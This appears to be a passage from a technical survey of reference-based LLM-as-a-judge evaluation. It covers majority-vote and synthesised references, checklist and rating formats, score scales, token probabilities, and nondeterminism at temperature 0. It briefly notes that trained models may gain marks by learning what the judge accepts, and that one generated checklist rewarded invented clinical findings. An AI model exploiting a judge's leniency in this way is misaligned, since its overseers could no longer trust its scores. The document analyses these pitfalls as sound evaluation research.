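A synthesiser can choose an answer that only a minority of the samples gave. On model B's hard questions, at least one of nine answers is right 68% of the time. A perfect synthesiser could pick out these right answers and raise the share of correct references from 70% to about 90%, even if it could only choose from the samples.

Knowing when to do this is difficult. On 37% of the easy questions, at least one of the nine answers is wrong, so there is a minority there too. Across the questions on which model B's answers disagree, the majority is right only about 56% of the time. The disagreement therefore hardly helps the synthesiser choose a side, so the synthesiser has to assess the reasoning. If it is another copy of model B, it tends to find the wrong answer convincing. It may still do better than a vote, because spotting a flaw in a solution can be easier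 than solving the problem.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 answers to each of 150 competition maths questions from three open models. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7% of the time. So when the majority was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time. In the remaining cases, a synthesiser would have to produce an answer that none of the samples gave to be right, which happens but seems to be rare.

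Ma and Zhang also tested three ways to replace a wrong majority. Each used eight further attempts and changed the answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed the answer. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong majorities per 100 questions and changed no correct ones to wrong ones. A more accurate second model corrected up to 9 per 100, but Ma and Zhang found no clear advantage over using that model alone.

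None of these methods had a model read and combine the 16 solutions, so their results are only indirect evidence about synthesis. They do suggest that new information, from a program or a better model, corrects more errors than further attempts of the same kind. The earlier tests of Compute as Teacher support synthesis more strongly, since the merged answer was usually right when it differed from the majority answer.

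### The judge's own answer as the reference

A reference can be better than a typical sample and still pass its author's mistakes on to the grades. This is easiest to see when the judge writes the reference alone. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven models answered questions from a range of tasks and then judged whether weaker models' answers to the same questions were correct. The researchers measured how strongly a judge's success in answering a question correlated with its success in judging answers to it.

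The judges were lenient, so the analysis had to control for whether the candidate answer was correct. On average, each judge accepted 11 to 22 percentage points more answers than were correct, so it graded correct answers well whether or not it knew the answer itself. With this control and no reference, the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. When the judge had its own answer in the prompt as a reference, the correlation was above 0.5 in 22 of the 33, and the average increase was about 0.35.

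A higher correlation means that the judge's verdicts depended more on whether its own answer was right, not that the judge became more accurate. In *No Free Labels*, giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference raised its agreement with people on questions it could answer and lowered it on those it couldn't. On MMLU-Pro, Lin and colleagues found that the method improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly, though they expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

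A synthesised reference should help the judge in proportion to how much more often it is right than the judge's own single answer. The reference improves considerably for a model like A, but for a model like B it improves only if the synthesiser can reject the majority answer on the hard questions. Otherwise, the judge will mark correct answers to those questions wrong almost every time.

### How much a match proves

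The two hypothetical models also show how much evidence a single match provides. Suppose the reference is the majority answer from nine samples, and the candidate is a tenth sample from the same model.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate answers that match the reference | 66% | 93% |
| Matching answers that are correct | 96% | 72% |
| Non-matching answers that are correct | 20% | 50% |

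Before the comparison, an answer from either model has a 70% chance of being correct. For model A, a match with the reference raises this to 96% and a mismatch lowers it to 20%, so the comparison is very informative. For model B, a match raises it only to 72% and a mismatch lowers it only to 50%. Someone who saw only the match rates would wrongly conclude that the comparison is more informative for model B, because its answers match the reference far more often.

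These figures again assume that all wrong answers to a question are the same. If they vary, a match is stronger evidence of correctness, because two wrong answers are unlikely to match by chance. This is the best reply to the objection that closeness to the reference measures only agreement. It works well for a long calculation with a numerical result but poorly for a yes-or-no question.

### A candidate better than the reference

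Even if the reference is better than a typical answer from the sampled model, it may be worse than the candidate. Suppose a third model, C, has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, and its wrong answers are the same as B's. C matches B's majority answers on 68% of questions, while B matches them on 93%, so B gets a much higher grade despite being much less accurate. A model that was always right would match on only 70%, because about 30% of the references are wrong.

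*A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) may be a real case. Eighteen models graded 6,081 student answers to programming tasks as incorrect, almost correct or correct. Jukiewicz measured each model's agreement with the teachers' grades and with the consensus, meaning the most common grade among the 18 models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed most closely with the teachers (0.470) but had the second-lowest agreement with the consensus (0.664). GPT-4.1 mini agreed most closely with the consensus (0.892) but less closely with the teachers (0.392).

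Jukiewicz warns that using the models' consensus as the standard risks circular reasoning. Models that resemble the group appear accurate, while an outlier loses marks even when it is right. If most of the models share an error, the standard will contain it too. In this study, each model also contributed to the consensus used to grade it.

The teachers' grades may not be the better standard, though. Jukiewicz notes that teachers can be tired, inattentive or too lenient, and that a consensus averages out some random errors. The teachers gave higher grades on average than any of the models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most generous model, so part of its agreement with them may come from shared leniency rather than better judgement. Finding out whether the teachers or the models were right would require a separate check of the students' programs.

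Combining the judges more carefully doesn't fully avoid the circularity. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) infer a weight for each judge from the judges' comparisons alone, without human labels. This produced better rankings than a simple average. A judge's weight closely follows how rarely it contradicts itself, for example by preferring text X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Contradictions are a good sign of carelessness, but a judge with a firm misconception may never contradict itself.

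On open-ended questions, a better candidate may include something that all the samples missed, such as a warning that two medicines are dangerous together. As with the advice about burns, the judge needs medical knowledge to tell a sound addition from a harmful one, and a judge with that knowledge needs a reference less.

### Correctness, quality and typicality

A match may be evidence that an answer is correct, that it is good, or that it is typical, meaning close to what the sampled model usually says. When the model usually gets a question right, a typical answer is also correct, so comparing answers with the reference measures both, but when it usually gets the question wrong, a correct answer is atypical and fails to match. A high grade on a set of mostly easy questions is therefore little evidence of whether the method measures correctness or typicality.

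Quality includes clarity, relevance and the right amount of detail, as well as correctness. "Saturn" and "Saturn, although the count changes as astronomers confirm new moons" both match a reference that names Saturn. Someone filling in a crossword would prefer the first, and someone writing an article might prefer the second. A judge that checks only the conclusion can't distinguish them, and overall similarity to the reference wouldn't show which one suits the reader. (Some judges also favour text that resembles their own writing, which can make typicality look like quality.)

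Sometimes the goal is to measure how typical an answer is. Suppose a researcher predicts that a model will answer "Jupiter" when asked which planet has the most known moons. If the model usually answers "Jupiter", the prediction is correct, even though the answer is false. The prediction should therefore be checked against the model's own samples rather than an expert's answer. The same applies when a developer wants to know whether an update has changed a model's usual answers.

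A synthesised reference is not ideal for this purpose, however. If six samples give Jupiter and two give Saturn, a good synthesiser might correctly write Saturn, which would make the researcher's accurate prediction look wrong. It might also combine details that never appear together in any sample. The most common answer is a safer standard, and the share of samples that match the prediction is more informative still. The samples should come from the model at the temperature people will use, because temperature changes these shares. More than eight samples are needed, because if six of eight give Jupiter, the estimated share of 75% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

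## Turning the comparison into a grade

An answer can partly agree with a reference. It may make half of the reference's points, or reach the same conclusion but add something dangerous. Whether such an answer passes, fails or gets a grade in between depends on the grading format, even if the judge understands both texts perfectly.

### One answer in four formats

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn from a hot pan. The synthesised reference makes four points: cool the burn under running water for twenty minutes, take off any rings, cover the burn loosely with cling film, and see a doctor if it is larger than your hand. The candidate answer is "Hold it under cool running water for twenty minutes, then cover it loosely with cling film."

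| Format | Instruction to the judge | Result | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match verdict | "Are the reference and the candidate answer equivalent? Reply YES or NO." | NO | 0 |
| Rating | "How closely does the candidate answer correspond to the reference, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (essentially identical)?" | 2 | 0.5 |
| Coverage | "List the separate points in the reference. For each, write YES if the candidate answer makes it and NO if it doesn't." | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
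| Checklist | "Does the candidate answer meet this criterion? Reply YES or NO." (repeated for each criterion) | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |

A model first has to write the checklist, using a prompt such as "Write at least five yes-or-no criteria for a good answer, based on this reference." Four of the criteria here are the reference's four points. The fifth, that the answer doesn't recommend butter or ice, comes from the model's general knowledge.

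If the candidate answer also recommended butter, its coverage would still be 0.5, because coverage is based only on points in the reference. The checklist grade would fall to 0.4. The rating might fall too, but only if the judge knew that butter is harmful or treated every addition as a difference.

Whether the judge finds a match depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. If the candidate answer and the reference are not equivalent but don't contradict each other, a judge asked to look only for contradictions would pass the candidate, while one asked to check for equivalence would fail it. The wording hardly matters when the reference is a single name or number, but it can decide the grade when the reference is advice.

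A rating allows for partial agreement, but each number needs a definition. *RECITE* (2026), a study on revising the entry criteria of clinical trials, defines all five levels of its scale. A 2 means partial correspondence with notable gaps, and a 3 means good correspondence with only minor differences. The judge in *RECITE* also gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on the same pair of texts.

Coverage and checklists show where an answer lost marks, but in their simplest form they treat all points as equally important. An answer containing only the advice to cool the burn under running water for twenty minutes would have a coverage of 0.25. An answer with only the other three points would get 0.75, although it omits the most important step. Someone could give that step more weight, but choosing the weights requires some medical knowledge.

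### Writing and counting criteria

The grade from a checklist also depends on how the checklist divides the content into criteria. The guidelines in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, require each criterion to test exactly one thing and not to depend on the others. If one criterion gave a mark for recommending running water and another gave a mark for recommending twenty minutes of running water, an answer that didn't mention running water would lose two marks for one omission.

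A criterion that combines several requirements causes the opposite problem, because an answer that meets most of them gets no credit. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt that lets the judge award 0 to 10 points for each criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* uses only yes-or-no criteria because people can label them reproducibly, while partial credit requires another scale and more subjective decisions about how to use it.

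The usual grade is the share of criteria that the answer meets. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an answer normally passes only if it meets all of them. This is reasonable if every criterion is essential, but it makes the result more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose an answer meets all ten criteria, and the judge wrongly marks each one as unmet with probability 0.05, independently. The answer's average share is still 0.95, but it passes only about 60% of the time.

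To combine grades from several questions, *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, divides the number of criteria a model met across all questions by the total number of criteria. A model that meets 5 of 5 criteria on one question and 3 of 15 on another scores 8/20, or 40%, whereas averaging the two questions' percentages would give 60%. Prosa's method gives more weight to questions with more criteria, so with synthesised references, a question could count for more just because the synthesiser wrote a longer answer.

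### Checklists and match verdicts in training

Jayalath and colleagues compared two of these formats by using them as rewards in Compute as Teacher. In one version, the judge decided whether each answer was equivalent to the synthesised reference. In another, the reward was the share of the n criteria on a checklist, derived from that reference, that the answer met:

R = (number of criteria to which the judge answers "yes") / n

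A third version used the checklists physicians wrote for HealthBench. The table shows the trained models' scores on 500 HealthBench conversations held out from training.

| Reward in training | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Match verdict | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Checklist from the synthesised reference | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
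| Physicians' checklist | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Checklists from the synthesised reference beat match verdicts for all three models. They also did about as well as the physicians' checklists for Qwen and Llama, and better for Gemma. This is surprising, since the final test used physicians' criteria too. The standard errors are about 0.01, but they reflect only the choice of test conversations, so another training run might give somewhat different results.

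Training on match verdicts made Llama much worse than it was before. Jayalath and colleagues think this happened because such coarse judgments are brittle. In their prompt, they call the reference the "ground truth answer" and tell the judge to be as strict as possible about whether the two answers are equivalent. Two long pieces of health advice would seldom pass that test, and if all eight answers to a question fail, the model has nothing to learn from the match verdicts. However, the researchers also penalised answers longer than 750 tokens, so Llama may have learned mainly to write less. A judge that looked only for contradictions might have done better.

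For Llama, they also tried writing the checklist from the question alone. The model trained this way scored 0.34, compared with 0.38 when the checklist came from the synthesised reference. The original model scored 0.29, so more than half of the improvement didn't require a reference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking sensible criteria one at a time, whatever their source.

GPT-4o judged the answers both in training and in the main evaluation, so the models could have gained marks by learning what GPT-4o tends to accept. All three rewards came from the same judge, so this problem affects the comparison between them less than it affects the overall gains. But the evaluation also checked criteria one by one, so any weakness of GPT-4o at that task would have favoured the models trained on checklists.

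In a separate test, Llama models replaced GPT-4o both in checking the criteria during training and in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 when a model of its own size checked the criteria, and 0.54 when Llama 3.3 70B did, so a stronger judge seems to help. Both scores are well above 0.38, presumably because the final Llama evaluator was more lenient than GPT-4o.

### Mistakes that a checklist inherits

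A checklist can turn an error in the reference into a requirement, even though it looks more objective than a single overall verdict. In one of Jayalath and colleagues' examples, a doctor gives the examination findings, test results and history of a man with a stroke and asks for a formal admission note. The checklist, which Qwen 3 4B wrote, requires the note to record that the patient has had no chest pain, no fainting and no recent falls. The doctor mentioned none of this, so a note could meet the criterion only by inventing the findings.

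The judge could hardly have detected this, because its prompt contains only the criterion and the answer. Neither that prompt nor the one for writing the checklist includes the doctor's message. Leaving it out keeps the prompts short, but it removes the easiest way to catch an invented detail. Someone adapting the method could include the question in both prompts and tell the checklist writer to drop any criterion that the question doesn't justify.

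The prompt for writing checklists also calls for criteria that make a high grade extremely hard to get. This may help in training because it leaves room for the eight answers' grades to differ. In an evaluation, it means that 0.6 can be a good grade, and that an answer graded 0.6 on one question may be better than one graded 0.8 on another.

### Two ratings averaged into one

Ragas, an open-source library for evaluating language models, combines a coarse rating with a precaution against the effects of order. Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* documentation describes its answer-accuracy score. A judge rates the candidate answer 0 if it is inaccurate or doesn't address the same question as the reference, 2 if it partly agrees with the reference, and 4 if it agrees exactly. The judge does this twice, with different prompts that present the candidate answer and the reference in different orders. If the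 two ratings are r₁ and r₂, the score is

(r₁/4 + r₂/4) / 2

The answer about the burn would probably get 2 from both prompts, for a score of 0.5. An answer that got 0 from one prompt and 4 from the other would also score 0.5, even though its ratings are at opposite ends of the scale. Keeping both ratings as well as the average would distinguish the two cases.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) used this score to test 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets. Three people rated each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against the same reference. For 36 of the judges, the correlation with the average human rating was at least 0.80. Because a judge can be consistently harsh and still have a high correlation, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa between each judge and each person. Only 27 judges met the researchers' standard on both measures. For kappa,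 that standard was roughly the level of agreement between two people (0.80).

Newer and larger models were not always better at this. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation, at 0.88. The chat version of GPT-5 had 0.81, slightly below a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. These results suggest that many models can apply a reference much as people do. But the people treated the reference as correct, so the results don't show whether a judge would detect a wrong one.

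### How the scale changes the grade

A judge may not treat 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100 as the same grade. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve graduate students and six models to score 150 items on all three scales. They allowed fractions, so even the 0–5 scale could express fine distinctions. They compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the scores are identical. Unlike a rank correlation, it falls if one group consistently gives higher scores.

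| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Open-ended chat (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Overall agreement with people was highest on the 0–5 scale, but its lead over the 0–100 scale is small enough to be noise. The best scale also varied between tasks, though each task had only 25 items. The 0–10 scale was the worst overall but did best on MT-Bench. The task and the judge both mattered far more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.816 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.596 with Mistral 7B.

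Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, varied only the range of permitted scores. GPT-5-mini graded its own answers to several benchmarks on thirteen ranges at temperature 0, with a reference answer in the prompt where one was available. To compare the ranges, the researchers converted each score s to a percentage:

100 × (s − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, the average grade was 97.4 on the 0–5 range, 93.3 on both 0–10 and 0–100, and 88.3 on the deliberately odd range of 0.3 to 0.7. On IFEval, which tests precise instruction-following, 24% of the grades differed by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0–100 ranges. Rounding to a whole number on the 0–5 range moves a grade by at most 10 points, so it can't explain these differences. (Some may be ordinary variation between runs.)

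The strangest results came from a scoring range of 6.2 to 7.2, where GPT-5-mini gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because of a bias towards round numbers. A 7.0 on this range converts to 80%, whereas the same judge gave full marks 78.9% of the time on the 0–5 range. Few people would choose such a range, but the result shows that converting scores to a common scale doesn't make them equivalent.

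Telling the judge to give the maximum grade to a fully correct answer helped a lot where correctness was clear. On MATH-500, the share of grades on the 6.2–7.2 range that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 range fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "fully correct" has no obvious meaning for many open-ended requests. The scale generally mattered less for maths, science and programming tasks than for writing and conversation.

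Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade eight models on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard using six grading ranges, and the models ranked in the same order every time. The choice of range therefore matters most when someone sets a pass mark or compares average grades from studies that used different ranges.

### Reading the probabilities behind a score

A printed score also discards the probabilities the judge gave the other scores. Here are the probabilities for two answers that a judge rates from 1 to 5.

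| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable score | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

With greedy decoding, both answers get a 4. The expected score is the sum of each possible score times its probability, which for answer A is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.2. Averaging many scores sampled at temperature 1 would approach the same value, but computing the expected score requires only one run.

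The same idea works for a match verdict. If the judge answers "yes" with probability 0.7, the grade can be 0.7 instead of 1. This grade measures how strongly the judge leans towards a match, not how likely the reference is to be right. If the reference wrongly names Jupiter as the planet with the most moons, the correct answer, "Saturn", should get a grade close to 0.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested both methods without references. The main problem with printed scores was ties. Each judge separately scored the two answers in each of 5,000 pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 3.3 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in 42.5%. A 1–10 scale reduced ties to 27.1%, but the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored lower rose from 7.4% to 11.7%.

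The next table shows how often the preferred answer received the higher score, averaged over ten sets of pairs. The researchers broke ties between printed scores at random.

| Judge | Printed score, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
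| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Expected scores did better for the first three judges but considerably worse for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, which was trained specifically for judging, didn't follow the new prompts and produced no usable probabilities. The researchers also trained small classifiers on the judges' internal activations to predict which answers were good. This raised Prometheus to 0.73 and matched Qwen's best result, but it requires access to the model's internals and examples of good and bad answers.

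The gains seem to come mostly from breaking ties. Expected scores did not improve the match with ratings that people or GPT-4 had given to single answers. Phi-4's average correlation with those ratings was 0.59 for both printed and expected scores, while Llama 3.3 70B's was 0.61 for printed scores and 0.60 for expected ones. Expected scores should therefore be most useful for choosing between similar answers. A reference might reduce the benefit by making the judge put more of its probability on one score, but this study didn't test that.

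The method also has practical drawbacks. The judges had to give the score immediately, because the method reads the probabilities at the first token of the reply. If a judge reasons in writing first, the probabilities of the final score depend on the reasoning it happened to write, and much of the uncertainty may already be gone. Some commercial models also don't provide token probabilities.

### Combining several judges' probabilities

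In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that expected scores usually agreed with human ratings better than the most probable score did, using six judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They tried five scoring ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range was the best for at least one combination. This is another reason not to treat 0–5 as the right scale for every task.

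The researchers then combined the six judges' probabilities before calculating a single expected score. For each possible score, they took a weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities. A small network trained on human ratings set the weights separately for each answer. Across ten combinations of dataset and scale, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.304 with equal weights and 0.383 with learned weights. The best single judge for each combination averaged 0.341, and the difference between this and the learned weights' average could be due to chance. When the researchers added six more combinations, the learned weights had a clearer advantage, with better results in 12 of the 16.

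A geometric mean favours scores the judges agree on, but it lets one judge veto a score by giving it a probability near zero. Suppose two judges each give a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 3 a probability of 0.2, while a third gives the 4 only 0.001 and the 3 0.5. With equal weights, the geometric mean is about 0.07 for the 4 and 0.27 for the 3, so the 3 wins even though two of the three judges prefer the 4. With an ordinary average, the 4 would win by 0.40 to 0.30.

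Something similar happened when Liu and colleagues graded translations on a 1–5 scale. The correlation with human ratings was 0.14 for the best single judge, almost zero for all six judges weighted equally, and 0.04 for all six with learned weights. The correlation rose to 0.16 when they kept only the two judges that did best on separate validation data and retrained the weights. To find the weak judges, they needed translations that people had already rated.

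## Why the same judge gives different grades on repeated runs

A judge can grade the same answer differently even when the prompt, reference and model stay the same. Above temperature 0, this happens mainly because each token is drawn at random. At temperature 0, it happens because tiny differences in the arithmetic can change which token ranks first.

Both effects depend on the gap between the scores of the leading tokens. The table shows how often a judge that replies with a single token, "yes" or "no", would give the less likely verdict.

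| Gap between the two scores | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 49% | 49% | Depends on the arithmetic |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% | 0% |

Random draws affect all three rows to some degree, but arithmetic differences matter only for near-ties. A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict makes hundreds of choices that can vary in these ways, and a different choice early on can change the rest of the explanation.

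### From rounding to a different verdict

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

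A model's scores come from many long sums, and a server doesn't always add them up in the same order. It processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Small programs called kernels carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. To keep the whole chip busy, they split up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a judge's scores, although their content never reaches the judge.

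*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies these changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature 0. The order of the additions stays fixed as long as the batch size does. When the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, they got exactly the same result every time. This counts against an earlier common explanation, that the variation arises because a chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

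The last digits matter only if two tokens are almost tied. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 0.03, and a different batch size shifts the gap by 0.05 towards "no". At temperature 0, the verdict changes from "yes" to "no". At temperature 1, the same shift would only lower the probability of "yes" from 50.7% to 49.5%.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens' scores have to be for batching to change which one ranks first. They ran a small Qwen model through 32,640 prediction steps, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps (0.19%). At all 62, the two best scores had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all steps. When they ran each text alone twice, no token changed.

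One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 distinct answers. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. Then 992 of the 1,000 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

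A one-token verdict is therefore much less likely to change between runs than a long explanation. If every token had a 0.2% chance of changing, a one-token verdict would change in 0.2% of runs, while a 300-token explanation would change in at least one place in about 45% of runs. Many of these changes would be harmless, like the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, but some could lead the judge to a different conclusion.

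Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities behind the text. They ran four models 50 times per setting, alongside varying batches of other prompts. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. The softmax function explains this. With two possible tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about

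p(1 − p)δ

For δ = 0.1, that is 2.5 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only 0.1 points at p = 0.99. The pattern was similar across models and graphics chips, so a judge's probabilities from a single run may be enough to identify which of its verdicts could change on a repeated run.

Fu and colleagues also expect these differences to matter above temperature 0. The effect on a judge's verdict is probably small compared with that of the random draw. For example, if the probability of "yes" moves from 50% to 52.5%, either verdict was already about equally likely.

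### The price of identical output

Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. In a separate speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved one. The improved kernels therefore took about 60% longer than the standard software, although the company had not yet put much effort into speed.

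People who rent a model from a provider can't replace its kernels. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic", and notes that hosted services don't guarantee identical output. Fixing the random seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable, doesn't solve the problem either, because some models' outputs still vary at temperature 0 with a fixed seed (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024, *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*).

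Someone who runs an open model can also use more precise numbers. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, the top token changed at 320 steps with bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format), at 45 steps with a more precise 16-bit format, and at none with 32-bit numbers. They estimate that 32-bit numbers take roughly twice the memory and computation.

They also tried to train models to leave larger gaps between the two best tokens. On school maths problems, the share of answers that changed between single and batched runs fell from 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 38.1% with their method, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes occurred at gaps as large as before, so the training could not rule them out. The trained models had at most about half a billion parameters, and a model large enough to be a good judge might respond differently to this training.

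A judge may also pass a repeatability test on prompts of one length but vary on slightly shorter ones. With texts of 512 tokens, one model gave the same scores at every batch size tested. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two tokens at more than half of the steps, while batches of 32 never changed it.

### How often judges change their verdicts

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, including writing, coding, reasoning and ethics. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0, without a reference. (A flip is a run that departs from the most common verdict.)

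| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average flip rate, T = 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate, T = 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate, T = 1 | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with no flips, T = 1 | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Average flip rate, T = 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

Flip rates varied widely between tasks, averaging only 2.9% on about half of them and 23.6% on the rest. The flip rate of 56% was possible because the judges could also declare a tie, so no verdict had to appear in at least half of the runs.

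These figures probably overstate how much an ordinary judge varies. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality as a stress test, and when the judges scored the answers separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Judges should change their verdicts less often when one answer is clearly better or a reference settles the question.

Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so a judge influenced by the order could change its verdict even if it had no randomness. This makes the results at temperature 0 hard to interpret. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical differences, but on one task GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, as expected if its verdict followed the order.

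The measured flip rate also depends on the number of runs. A judge that is equally likely to give either of two verdicts has an average flip rate of about 44% in sets of 50 runs but only 38% in sets of ten, because small sets are more often lopsided by chance. This could explain part of the apparent improvement at temperature 0.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found far fewer changes of verdict when they kept the order of the answers fixed. They had a judge compare 800 pairs of answers 20 times each. They estimated that a new verdict would match the most common one at least 97% of the time, a flip rate of 3% or less, compared with about 14% in Yagubyan's experiment. The pairs and possibly the judges differed, so the fixed order may explain only part of the gap. The 97% is an average over pairs, so some pairs may flip much more often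 than 3% of the time. For example, if nine pairs in ten never flipped and the tenth flipped 30% of the time, the average flip rate would still be 3%.

Temperature made little difference in their tests. They showed two Qwen3 judges each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often a judge's two verdicts were inconsistent. Across five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller judge was inconsistent on 37.8% to 37.9% of pairs in the harder set of answers, and the larger one on 40.5% to 41.5%. Most of the inconsistency must therefore have come mainly from the judges' sensitivity to order, not from random draws.

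Feng and colleagues ran the whole test ten times with the smaller judge, and the overall inconsistency rate had a standard deviation of only about 0.0015. Individual verdicts could still have changed between runs, because the rate averages over 9,750 pairs and random changes largely cancel out.

### Scores that vary while the ranking holds

Temperature had a much clearer effect on numerical scores in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026). A judge scored 30 answers for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. It scored each answer from −10 to 10, five times at each of three temperatures.

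| Temperature | Average standard deviation of an answer's five scores | Rank correlation with the intended level of sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.88 |

The scores became much less repeatable as the temperature rose, but the ranking was equally good at all three temperatures.

However, the answers in this test were easy to rank. The researchers had produced them at three widely separated levels: strongly opposed to the user, neutral and extremely flattering. In their larger set, the average scores at these levels were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5, so a random error of one point could hardly move an answer from the first group above the others. They also averaged each answer's five scores before ranking, which removed much of the randomness. If the answers were similar in quality and each was scored only once, a standard deviation of 1 could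 easily change the order.

When Yagubyan's judges scored answers one at a time from 1 to 10, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, and this variation made up 45% of the total variance. The share was so high partly because nearly all the answers were good and differed little in quality. But the same is true whenever someone chooses between two good answers, so a single score of 9 against a single 8 is weak evidence that one is better.

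### How many votes are enough

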